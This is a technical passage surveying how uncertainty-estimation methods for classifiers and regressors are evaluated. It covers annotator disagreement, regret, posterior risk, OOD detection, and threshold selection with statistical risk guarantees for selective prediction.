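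*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds on this criticism but still uses calibration error. It computes the error against labels drawn at random from the annotator distribution, so the ideal confidence is the share of people who chose the predicted class. The table gives this error in percent for temperature scaling fitted in three ways. The fit in the last column uses only majority labels, softened by the model's average uncertainty.

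| Data | Model | Fitted to majority labels | Fitted to annotator distributions | Fitted to softened majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10H | ViT-B/16 | 4.48 | 0.85 | 2.37 |
| ChaosNLI | RoBERTa-Large | 10.55 | 3.22 | 4.16 |
| ChaosNLI | DeBERTa-v3 | 11.63 | 3.45 | 2.65 |

One randomly chosen label per calibration image worked as well as the full distribution of labels, with an error of 1.45 percent for the ResNet-50. A single random label is enough for the same reason that single labels can test a measure of conditional risk. Taking the majority label removes the dissenting labels, which are the evidence that lower confidence was appropriate.

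The last column gives reason for caution about such improvements, because most of the gain came from lowering the model's confidence in general, which requires no knowledge of which inputs people disagree about. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports a similar result for the severity of cyberbullying, where a 12-parameter correction applied after training recovered most of the match to the annotators' distributions. A test of an aleatoric measure should therefore also check whether the measure ranks inputs by how much people disagree about them.

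### What the votes contain

People can give different labels because the input is ambiguous or because they are careless, and attention checks remove only the most careless workers. Suppose a CIFAR-10H worker clicks at random on one trial in five. That worker passes each check with probability 0.82 and gets at least eight of ten checks right about three times in four. In ChaosNLI, the accuracy of workers who had passed the entry test levelled off at about 92 percent on items with a nearly unanimous answer.

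Entropy is sensitive to such lapses because they spread clicks over many classes. If 4 percent of the clicks on a clear photograph are random among ten classes, the annotator distribution has an entropy of 0.23 nats. A photograph of a cat that 6 percent of careful annotators label as a dog has the same entropy. An aleatoric measure that correctly gives the clear photograph a lower value scores worse for doing so.

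Unclear instructions and categories also produce disagreement. In one ChaosNLI item, a woman crafts a design on a loom, and annotators judge the statement that she is sewing. The votes split 35, 31 and 34 among the three answers, probably because people differ over whether weaving counts as sewing. A sentence in the instructions could settle this without changing the item. Schmarje and colleagues list imprecise task descriptions, poor images and subjective interpretation as causes of ambiguous labels.

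People may also disagree because they hold different standards. If half of the labellers find a joke offensive, the annotator distribution is an even split, even though every labeller may be certain. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) argues that methods built to predict correctness do not transfer directly to such tasks. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a single distribution for all annotators is a simplification, because the pooled votes may not describe any group of annotators. A model given a labeller's group could predict that labeller's answer with confidence, so some of the disagreement reflects information missing from the input.

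The labellers and the model may also have been given different images. For the Benthic dataset, Schmarje and colleagues took existing labels for objects in seafloor photographs and cropped each photograph to the object. Suppose two crops look the same, but the surroundings show that one object is a sponge and the other a coral, so people label each one unanimously. If a model is given only the crops and assigns each class a probability of one half, the measured Bayes risk is 0 and the measured regret is 0.25 under squared loss. Given the crops alone, the Bayes risk is 0.25 and the regret is 0, since no predictor could do better.

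The opposite error occurs when a model gets more information from the input than the labellers did. If an image's pixels determine its class but 30 percent of hurried workers misread it, a model that correctly gives that class a probability of 1 has a measured regret of 0.09, which the test wrongly treats as ignorance.

### From disagreement to irreducible uncertainty

Tao and colleagues call annotator disagreement "irreducible aleatoric uncertainty inherent to the task". Two cases show when that step is justified.

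Suppose a photograph is so blurred that half of the people who see it answer cat and half answer dog. More training data would not reduce this uncertainty, because a model that receives only the blurred photograph cannot do better than an even split. A better camera would reduce it, but the sharper photograph would be a different input, and aleatoric uncertainty is usually said to be relative to the given input. The definition used by Paplhám and colleagues supports this, since it sets the Bayes risk at an input $x$ by the label distribution at that same $x$. Calling the uncertainty "irreducible" therefore means only that it cannot be reduced for the given input.

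Now suppose that general doctors look at a photograph of a skin lesion, and 60 percent call it a melanoma. Specialists look at the same photograph, and 98 percent do. Here the input has not changed, so the reply about the given input does not apply. Most of the general doctors' disagreement came from what they had not learned, which is epistemic uncertainty on the part of the labellers. The choice of readers also reverses the verdict on a model. Under squared loss, these are the results for two predictions:

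| Predicted probability of melanoma | Regret measured against general doctors | Regret measured against specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.144 |
| 0.98 | 0.144 | 0 |

The general doctors' disagreement can still be treated as aleatoric if the label is defined as the answer of a doctor drawn at random from that group. The Bayes risk is then 0.24, and more labels from the same group would not lower it. But a model with zero regret would then reproduce the group's mistakes in the right proportions. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the labellers as well as the input, and a clinic that wants to know whether the lesion is a melanoma needs a different reference, such as a biopsy.

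Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreements about textual inference were reproducible, but this does not show that the inputs were ambiguous, because poorly trained readers would reproduce their errors too. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses better evidence, persistent disagreement among experts, which it argues often reflects true ambiguity. A direct check would be to have better-trained readers relabel a sample of the inputs with more time. If their votes converge, at least part of the original disagreement came from something other than the input.

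The medical experiments by Tao and colleagues cannot settle the question for skin lesions. Tao and colleagues found no public study in which several readers labeled each image in their main dataset, so they simulated nine dermatologists per image from a table of how often doctors confuse each pair of conditions. The simulated disagreement depends only on the condition, so a textbook melanoma and a doubtful one have the same probability of each label.

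### Five labels or fifty

Even with ideal labellers, a few votes give only a rough estimate of $p$. Suppose 5 percent of people dissent on an image. Five labels will all agree with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$, and fifty with probability $0.95^{50} = 0.08$. With five labels, most such images look the same as images on which nobody would ever dissent. The true entropy is 0.20 nats, but the entropy computed from five labels averages only 0.12.

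In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original labellers had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the items they had selected for low agreement. Some of the new disagreement may have come from careless labelling, but the items were clearly less settled than the original labels suggested. Small samples also make the majority label unreliable. With 100 labels per item, the majority label differed from the original on 25 percent of the selected SNLI items and 32 percent of the selected MNLI items.

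Published agreement figures have the same bias. If annotators are equally likely to give an image either of two labels, the more common label in a sample of five has an average share of 69 percent. Agreement on datasets with few labels per image, such as Pig and Benthic, therefore looks higher than it would with fifty labels per image.

The effect on regret is more serious, because it moves uncertainty from one component to the other. Let $\hat p$ be the share of $n$ independent labels that say cat, and $q$ the model's probability for cat. Under squared loss, the expected values of the measured regret and Bayes risk are

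$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-\hat p)^2\big] = (q-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat p(1-\hat p)\big] = p(1-p) - \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

The measured regret is too high by $p(1-p)/n$, and the measured Bayes risk is too low by the same amount. Their sum, the conditional risk, is right on average. For an ambiguous image on which the model is perfect, with $p = q = 0.5$, the average results are:

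| Labels | Measured Bayes risk | Measured regret | Measured conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

With five labels, the model's regret on this image appears as large as it would be for an unambiguous cat to which it gave a probability of only 0.78. This inflation is largest where people disagree most, so a measure that only detects ambiguous images will appear to detect regret.

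With more than two classes and Brier loss, the inflation is $(1-\sum_y p(y)^2)/n$. This adds about 0.065 to the measured regret for an image with a 65 to 35 split and seven labels, typical of Pig, but 0.002 for one with a 95 to 5 split and 51 labels, typical of CIFAR-10H. Regret measured on CIFAR-10H is much more trustworthy in this respect.

For squared loss, two or more labels per image are enough to correct the average regret. The quantity $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ has expected value exactly $p(1-p)/n$, so an experimenter can subtract it from the measured regret. If the model predicts 0.5 and the votes split three to two, the measured regret is 0.01 and the correction is 0.06, which gives −0.05. A negative regret is meaningless for a single image, but the corrected values average out to the true mean over the images a selector accepts. The correction does not fix the best possible regret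 curve, which experimenters need to normalise the area. That curve orders images by their measured regret, so it fits the noise in the votes and looks better than any real measure could.

Total variation distance to the votes is not a proper scoring rule when the votes are few, although Baan and colleagues describe it as one. A proper scoring rule gives a truthful prediction the best expected score. With two classes, the distance is $|q-\hat p|$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of one class and $\hat p$ is that class's share of the votes. Its expected value is smallest when $q$ is the median of $\hat p$. If 90 percent of people would say cat, five labels are unanimous for cat 59 percent of the time, so the median is 1 and the best-scoring prediction is complete certainty. The squared distance avoids this problem because its expected value is smallest at the mean of $\hat p$, which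 is the true proportion $p$.

The number of labels needed depends on the question. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that measurements of polarisation between groups of annotators became little more reliable beyond about 20 labels per item. Some variability in the estimates remained even with very many annotators, which the paper attributes to noise in the data. But 20 labels are too few to separate slight disagreement from none, since an item on which 5 percent of people dissent will look unanimous 36 percent of the time.

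## Whether the tests agree with each other and with known uncertainty

If the proxy tests all measured one property, a method that did well on one would usually do well on the rest. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this on thirteen tasks. They reimplemented nineteen methods, each combining a way of training or extending a network with a measure of its uncertainty. They ran all nineteen on CIFAR-10 and eighteen on ImageNet, where the other had memory problems.

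On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance was the best of the eighteen methods at telling ordinary photographs from artificially corrupted ones, but the worst at separating the model's errors from its correct predictions. It also had almost no correlation with human disagreement. It led in detecting corruptions because it was the only method that Mucsányi and colleagues trained to detect corruptions of exactly that severity, and the lead disappeared when they made the corruptions one level stronger. Evidential networks, which predict a second-order distribution directly instead of comparing several networks, were the best at separating errors from correct predictions. They lost that advantage in the rejection test because they classified less accurately.

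These are the correlations between results on ImageNet, across all methods and all ways of turning a second-order distribution into one number. Error detection is measured by the AUROC for errors, and rejection by the area under the accuracy curve.

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Error detection and human disagreement | 0.76 |
| Error detection and rejection | 0.36 |
| Rejection and human disagreement | 0.32 |
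| OOD detection and human disagreement | 0.21 |
| OOD detection and error detection | −0.25 |
| OOD detection and rejection | −0.27 |

Error detection and rejection both test how well a score finds mistakes, yet their correlation is only 0.36. The rejection area correlates much more strongly with plain accuracy, at 0.82. We would expect the high value in the first row if models err most often on images that people find ambiguous.

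Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether methods can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For the twelve methods that give a second-order distribution, they used the average entropy as the aleatoric estimate and mutual information as the epistemic one. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. They conclude that the two estimates capture the same kind of uncertainty.

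Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer training images in the regions where images are ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, the highest correlation they found between the entropy of human labels and a method's epistemic estimate. That limit is probably too low, and the correlation between the true components could be considerably higher. Ties among images with unanimous labels lower the measured correlation, and the calculation compares a reference value for aleatoric uncertainty with only an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

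They also point out that the Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary network have a correlation of only 0.15. Weakly correlated pairs are therefore possible, but the Mahalanobis distance counted as the epistemic score in this pair because it detected corrupted images, which is a different task from finding regret.

### Six measures on the same networks

Wang and colleagues computed six measures from the same predictions, so that differences between networks would not affect the comparison. Three use the second-order distribution: mutual information, label-wise variance (the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes) and a Wasserstein distance (how far the members lie from the single distribution closest to them all). The other three use the credal set: the entropy difference, the generalized Hartley measure and the total-variation diameter. The table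 gives means over six kinds of ensemble or Bayesian network trained on CIFAR-10, with ten runs of each.

| Measure | Area under the accuracy–rejection curve | AUROC against SVHN | AUROC against Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.9807 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.9815 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.9823 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Entropy difference | 0.9764 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
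| Generalized Hartley | 0.9822 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Total-variation diameter | 0.9819 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

The rejection areas run only from 0.976 to 0.982, while the AUROCs against SVHN run from 0.766 to 0.830. The Wasserstein distance scores highest in the rejection test and generalized Hartley in both OOD tests. Wang and colleagues say the rejection areas vary little because all six measures act on the same predictions, different measures often reject the same images, and the networks are already accurate before they reject anything.

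The difference also looks smaller than it is because both areas are close to 1. The area is 0.0236 below 1 for the entropy difference and 0.0177 below 1 for the Wasserstein distance, so the average error rate on accepted images is a third higher with the entropy difference. The Wasserstein distance leads generalized Hartley by 0.0001, which is too little to matter to a user, although the Wasserstein distance did better in the paired significance tests.

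The ranking of the six measures in the rejection test has a rank correlation of 0.77 with their ranking in out-of-distribution detection on SVHN, but only 0.14 with their ranking on Fashion-MNIST. The main cause is the entropy difference measure, which comes last in the rejection test and second on Fashion-MNIST. How well the rejection and out-of-distribution tests agree therefore depends on the choice of out-of-distribution dataset.

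Wang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection reveals differences between the representations more readily than rejection does. It does spread the measures further apart, but the best possible detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, so a wide spread of AUROCs does not mean that the test orders measures by how well they capture epistemic uncertainty.

### Adding regret to the comparison

Neither of these benchmarks has a reference value for epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues added one by computing the regret $E$ from annotator distributions. They trained fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 with one label per image, then rejected CIFAR-10H images in the order of each method's epistemic estimate. They scored each method by the area under the curve of average regret on the accepted images against coverage, normalised so that ordering by the true regret scores 0 and a random order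 scores 1. They also tested the same networks on OOD detection, with CIFAR-100 as the near set and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the far sets.

Five of the fourteen methods show how far the results diverge (ranks in brackets):

| Method | Regret area, log loss | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.153 (1) | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) |
| SWAG | 0.246 (2) | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) |
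| SNGP | 0.370 (3) | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.478 (8) | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) |
| NatPN | 1.858 (14) | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) |

SWAG fits a normal distribution to the parameters a network passes through near the end of training, then samples networks from it. SNGP puts a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, on top of a network and limits how much the network can distort distances between inputs. NatPN predicts a second-order distribution in a single pass.

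Across all fourteen methods, the regret ranking has a rank correlation of 0.18 with near OOD detection and 0.04 with far OOD detection. Training noise cannot explain such low values, since the regret rankings from two random seeds correlate at 0.93 and the OOD rankings at 0.91. Even this slight agreement depends on NatPN, whose scores are mostly inverted and which comes last in all three rankings. Without it, the correlations fall to −0.03 for near OOD detection and −0.20 for far.

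The disagreement is smaller on some other data. Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison on the eight other real datasets in the DCIC suite and left out three whose regret rankings were unstable between seeds. The median correlation with OOD detection on the other five was 0.21. On the age guesses in APPA-REAL, it was 0.64 for the near set and 0.47 for the far sets. The methods ranked differently again in active learning, where a method picks the inputs for people to label next.

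The regret ranking also depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under log, Brier and zero-one loss correlate with each other at only 0.25 to 0.44. The evidential network ranks first under log loss and thirteenth under Brier loss.

Under log loss, the evidential network has the best normalised area but the worst raw one, 0.81 compared with 0.11 for SWAG. It orders the images well, but its predictions carry so much regret that the accepted images, averaged over all coverages, still have more of it than under any other method. Underconfidence probably explains both results. If every annotator calls an image a cat, the log-loss regret is minus the logarithm of the network's probability for cat, which is 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 nats at 0.9. As long as the network picks the right class, any measure that rises as its top probability falls will put such images in the correct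 order. An underconfident network can therefore do well on the normalised area without a separate estimate of what it has failed to learn.

### Why the rejection test agrees with regret

Selective prediction, scored by the conditional risk $T$ under the annotator distribution, ranks the fourteen methods in nearly the same order as regret does, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data and the networks. People nearly always agree on these images, so the Bayes risk is mostly close to zero and $T$ is close to $E$. The rank correlation between true risk and true regret over the test images is 0.99, so a method must order the images in nearly the same way to do well on either test.

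The agreement can disappear when a model learns how people disagree. On the DCIC datasets, Paplhám and colleagues trained each method once on majority labels and once on the full annotator distributions. The results for Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree photographs, changed as follows:

| Training labels | Share of risk that is regret | Correlation of risk and regret over images | Agreement between the two rankings of methods |
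|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Annotator distribution | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

Training on the annotator distributions removed much of the regret. Most of the remaining risk came from ambiguous images that no method could predict better, so a score that identifies risky images then mainly identifies ambiguous ones. The regret rankings from two seeds still correlated at 0.82, so the fall to 0.25 is not just noise.

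Pig, the dataset of tail injuries, fits this explanation less well. With training on annotator distributions, the correlation of risk and regret over images was 0.50, slightly lower than on Treeversity#6, yet the two rankings of methods agreed at 0.81. Two tests can require different orderings of the images and still rank methods alike if some methods do better on both.

### The Pareto gap

Between the risk test and the regret test lie tasks that limit both quantities at once, and the best score for each of them is a weighted sum of $A$ and $E$. A method with accurate separate estimates of the two could handle every such task by changing the weights. Paplhám and colleagues measure how far a method falls short of this with a quantity they call the Pareto gap, calculated in four steps:

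1. Using the true $A$ and $E$, find the coverage, risk and regret that the best selectors reach, for 51 weightings and every possible threshold. No selector can improve on one of these three values without doing worse on another.
2. Find the values that the method reaches with weighted sums of its own two estimates.
3. For each of the best points, measure the distance to the nearest point that the method reaches, counting only the values on which the method does worse.
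4. Average these distances and divide by the average for a random ordering.

A gap of 0 means the method reaches every optimal trade-off, and 1 means it does no better than chance. Risk and regret are expressed as fractions of their values at full coverage. Suppose an optimal point has coverage 0.80, risk 0.50 and regret 0.30, and the method's nearest point has 0.75, 0.52 and 0.25. The method falls short by 0.05 on coverage and 0.02 on risk, and its lower regret does not offset these shortfalls, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.054$. The method's weights and thresholds are chosen on the test data, so a real user would do somewhat worse than the gap suggests.

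The results challenge the idea that a high correlation between a method's two estimates is itself a failure. On CIFAR-10H, under log loss:

| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Pareto gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.064 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.77 | 0.262 |
| SNGP | 0.64 | 0.255 |
| NatPN | −0.63 | 0.280 |

The evidential network's two estimates are almost perfectly correlated, yet its gap is the smallest, a quarter of the gap for SNGP, whose estimates are much less correlated. The true Bayes risk and regret have a correlation of 0.87 on these images, and if the true values rise and fall together, accurate estimates of them must too. When risk and regret rank the images in the same order, every weighted sum that an optimal selector could use also ranks them in that order, so a second estimate is unnecessary.

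On Pig, with networks trained on annotator distributions, the true components have a correlation of −0.16, so if a method's two estimates rise together there, they cannot both be accurate. Separate estimates had the most room to help on Pig and Treeversity#6, but for the median method, the best weighted sum had a gap only 4 percent smaller than the best single estimate on Pig and 9 percent smaller on Treeversity#6. The remaining median gaps were 0.40 and 0.28. On most of the other datasets, one good score is almost enough for every trade-off, so those datasets cannot be used to test whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

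### Posterior risk

Posterior risk is the name that Wizgall and colleagues give to their alternative to regret, the model's loss averaged over the functions that remain plausible given the training data. To know which functions those are, they made up the targets. They kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated each task in three steps:

1. Choose a prior, meaning a probability distribution over functions. They used Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees and small Bayesian neural networks.
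2. Draw one function from the prior as the truth and add noise of known variance to get the training targets.
3. Update the same prior on the training data and draw 1,000 functions from the result, the posterior.

The prior in the third step is the one that generated the truth, so the posterior gives each function the correct weight. Let $\hat y$ be the model's prediction at one input, $m$ and $v$ the mean and variance of the plausible functions there, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. Under squared loss,

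$$\text{posterior risk} = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{v + (\hat y - m)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The variance $v$ reflects how much the data leave undetermined. The last term is the distance between the model's prediction and the best possible prediction from the same data.

Two inputs show how this differs from the alternatives. At the first, data are sparse. The plausible functions have mean 5 and variance 4, the model predicts 6, and the true value happens to be 6. At the second, data are plentiful but the model is too simple to fit them. The plausible functions have mean 5 and variance 0.1, the model predicts 7, and the true value is 5.1.

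| Input | Posterior variance | Posterior epistemic value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse data, lucky prediction | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Plentiful data, poor fit | 0.1 | 4.1 | 3.61 |

The posterior epistemic value is high both at the input where the fit is poor and at the input where data is lacking. Posterior variance, which many Bayesian methods try to estimate, does not detect the poor fit, and regret does not detect the lack of data.

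Regret and the posterior epistemic value are closely related, because the average regret over all the plausible functions is exactly $v + (\hat y - m)^2$. The actual regret is one draw from the values being averaged, just as the loss on one label is one draw from the losses that average to the conditional risk. So even a perfect estimate of the posterior value would match the actual regret only loosely on individual inputs.

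Combining the 13 datasets and three priors with four patterns of noise and two patterns of data coverage gives 312 tasks. Wizgall and colleagues ran 17 methods on each, with ten repetitions. The average rank correlation between a method's estimate and the true posterior value ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. A version of SNGP and a variational Gaussian process did best on both. Every method tracked the posterior variance more closely than the full epistemic value, so their estimates tend not to reflect the errors in their own predictions. All the methods tracked the actual regret only weakly, as expected given the role of luck.

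An evidential regression network was one of the two worst methods. An evidential classifier came first in the log-loss regret ranking on CIFAR-10H, but the two results do not conflict because the models perform different tasks and have different output distributions. Still, the classifier's success is no reason to trust other evidential methods.

Known targets also make it possible to check whether aleatoric and epistemic estimates are too closely correlated. Wizgall and colleagues subtract the correlation of the true components from that of the estimates. A deep ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36. The true noise had a correlation of 0.42 with the posterior variance and 0.26 with the ensemble's posterior epistemic value, so the estimates were slightly too weakly correlated by the first definition of epistemic uncertainty and slightly too strongly correlated by the second. The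 estimates of NGBoost-NIG, a boosted-tree method, had a correlation of 1.00, which is too high under either definition. The method divides the aleatoric estimate by a learned amount of evidence to get the epistemic one, and this left the order of the inputs almost unchanged.

### White wine and red wine

Wizgall and colleagues then tested whether OOD detection picks the methods with the best epistemic estimates. They trained 19 methods on the chemical measurements of white wines, with synthetic targets, and used each method's epistemic estimate to tell red wines from held-out white wines. They compared the methods' ranking on this task with their ranking by agreement with the truth over the whole benchmark.

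They measure agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is calculated by adding up each method's ranks and measuring how much the totals vary. For two rankings, $W$ is 1 when they are identical, because the totals then vary as much as possible, and 0 when one is the reverse of the other, because every method then has the same total. Without ties, $W = (1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings, so unrelated rankings have a $W$ of about 0.5, not 0.

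With all the wines, $W$ was 0.89, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.78. Red wines differ so much from white ones that the Mahalanobis distance to the training data alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.98. Wizgall and colleagues then selected red and white wines at equal distances, on average 134 of each. The agreement mostly vanished:

| True value behind the benchmark ranking | $W$, all wines | $W$, matched for distance | Equivalent $\rho$, matched |
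|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior epistemic value | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Posterior variance | 0.92 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Regret | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

A model should be more uncertain about the matched red wines than about the matched white wines. In the tasks with a Gaussian-process prior, the true posterior variance was 1.36 times as high on the reds, and using it to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of 0.643. A deep ensemble had a similar AUROC in the same tasks, 0.645, but among the white wines its estimates had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true variance after allowing for distance. The same correlation was 0.90 for the variational Gaussian process, but its AUROC over all the matched tasks was only 0.534.

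A method can therefore score as well as the true epistemic uncertainty on an OOD test while estimating that uncertainty badly elsewhere. It can also fail the test despite estimating the uncertainty well on familiar inputs. This evidence comes from one distribution shift and a small matched sample, so it shows that both cases occur but gives little indication of how common they are.

### Regret and posterior risk as references

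Paplhám and colleagues calculate regret from real images and human labels, so it is affected by careless clicks, small numbers of votes and mistakes that a whole group of annotators shares. It is also affected by luck, and it combines errors from too little data, an unsuitable model and imperfect training in one number. The study uses only one network architecture for each dataset.

The values used by Wizgall and colleagues have none of the label problems, but they are correct only because the experimenters invented the targets, and another prior would give other true values. The method rankings under the three priors agreed well, with a $W$ of 0.81, and the three best and two worst methods stayed the same. But tree-based methods had an average rank of 9.0 when the true function came from trees and 12.8 otherwise. Nobody can tell which prior is closest to the functions behind real data.

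The experiments cover only regression on tables of numbers, so they do not show how well the methods estimate uncertainty for images or text. The noise in these tasks is known and does not depend on the function, but in classification the Bayes risk at an input usually depends on which function is true. The aleatoric value would then be an average over the plausible functions.

The choice between the two references may matter less for ranking methods than the dispute over definitions suggests. Wizgall and colleagues ranked the methods on their tasks separately by agreement with the posterior epistemic value, the posterior variance and the regret. The three rankings had a $W$ of 0.93, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.9. Luck strongly affects the regret at one input but mostly averages out over thousands of simulated tasks. Paplhám and colleagues have far fewer datasets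 to average over, and all the images in a dataset share one true labelling, so luck may affect their rankings more.

### Reading a low rank correlation

If two reproducible tests ranked methods by how well they estimate the same quantity, their rankings would agree. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings from OOD detection and regret have a low correlation. A good OOD result there is therefore no evidence that a method orders images by their regret, which has to be tested directly. This alone does not show which test is the better guide to epistemic uncertainty, and choosing regret as the reference requires a separate argument about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean.

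A correlation over fourteen methods also estimates the strength of the relationship only imprecisely. If we treat the methods as a random sample, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.65, so moderate agreement remains possible. But the methods are not a random sample, because several are variants of the same idea, such as dropout at two different rates.

Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The deep ensemble ranks first for near OOD detection and eighth for regret, but its regret area is only 0.04 worse than that of the method in fifth place. When many methods have similar results, small changes in those results can reorder the methods and lower the correlation.

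Changing the dataset can alter a test's ranking of methods as much as changing the test does. For nine of their thirteen tasks, Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation below 0.5 between the methods' order on CIFAR-10 and their order on ImageNet. A low correlation between two tests on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to their correlation on another. High correlations are no more stable. On Treeversity#6, the correlation between the rankings by risk and by regret fell from 0.98 to 0.25 when only the training labels changed.

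## From a good ranking to a decision to abstain or defer

A deployed system receives its inputs one at a time, so it compares each input's uncertainty with a threshold set in advance, since it cannot rank all the inputs and reject the most uncertain fifth. To set the threshold well, someone must know how much error is acceptable, have labelled data to set it on, and allow for the chance that those data were unusually easy.

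If a clinic can say how many times worse a wrong reading is than a referral, Chow's rule gives the threshold, provided the score is an accurate probability of error. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) argues that this comparison is often hard to make. Its method instead lets the user set a risk limit, for example that at most 3 percent of accepted scans may be misread. It then looks for the threshold that accepts the most inputs within that limit, so the score only needs to rank inputs well.

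A point measured on a risk–coverage curve does not guarantee the same accuracy on new data. The best vision transformer that Galil and colleagues tested was 99 percent accurate on the 47 percent of ImageNet test images whose confidence scores passed a threshold. Its accuracy at the same threshold could be lower by chance on new images from the same source.

### Twenty errors in a thousand

Suppose a clinic fixes a threshold and then labels 1,250 randomly chosen scans. The model accepts 1,000 of them and misreads 20, an observed risk of 2 percent. The true risk could be higher. With $k$ errors among $m$ accepted inputs, the one-sided upper limit is the risk $b$ at which so few errors would have only a small probability $\delta$:

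$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 2.9 percent. The clinic can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 3 percent, but not that it is below 2.5 percent.

This calculation assumes that the clinic chose the threshold before it saw these labels. Now suppose it tries 11 thresholds and keeps the one that accepts the most scans while still appearing safe. Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being below the true risk, so the chance that at least one of them is too low could be as high as 55 percent. The search also favours thresholds that were lucky on this sample. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. The same 20 errors then support a weaker claim:

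| Candidates | $\delta$ for each | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| 11 | 0.0045 | 3.5% |
| 315 | 0.00016 | 4.1% |

### The guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv

Their algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, keeps the number of candidates small through a binary search:

1. Sort the $n$ calibration inputs by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Compute the upper limit on the risk of the accepted inputs, using $\delta$ divided by $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$.
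3. If the limit is below the target, try a threshold that accepts more inputs. Otherwise, try one that accepts fewer.
4. Halve the remaining range each time and stop after $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps.

For the clinic's 1,250 scans, that makes 11 steps, as in the middle row of the table.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with $\delta = 0.001$. With a target error rate of 1 percent, a network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 78.6 percent of the held-out images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. On ImageNet, they counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. With a target of 2 percent, a ResNet-50 accepted 59 percent of the images and got 1.9 percent of those wrong.

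These results do not fit the stated confidence of 99.9 percent. At the 1 percent target, the published figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted calibration images. For those counts, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5 percent on the error rate, but the paper reports 0.99 percent. All the held-out error rates were below their targets, but often by less than the safety margin the method should leave. The proof also treats each threshold as fixed, although the labels seen at one step determine the next threshold.

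### Fixing the candidates first

Newer methods avoid that difficulty by listing the candidates before anyone looks at the calibration labels. *ShiftGuard* fixed 315 rules in advance, combining five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. With entropy as the score, the chosen rule accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images and made 15 errors, or 1.8 percent. The upper limit on the error rate would have been 2.7 percent for a single fixed threshold, but correcting for 315 rules raised it to 4.03 percent. The rule's error rate on the test set was 2.05 percent, so the main drawback of the search was lost coverage. Coverage was also lower with fewer labels. For a target of 5 percent, the certified rule accepted 85 percent of the test images with 1,000 calibration images and 71 percent with 250.

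Another way to avoid the correction is to choose the rule on separate development data. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves a guarantee for this method using a single limit on fresh calibration data, but the user has to label both sets. It also proves a guarantee for a corrected search over a fixed grid. Some papers search without a correction and say so. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026), for example, scans many thresholds with limits that are each valid for only one threshold, so it claims no finite-sample guarantee.

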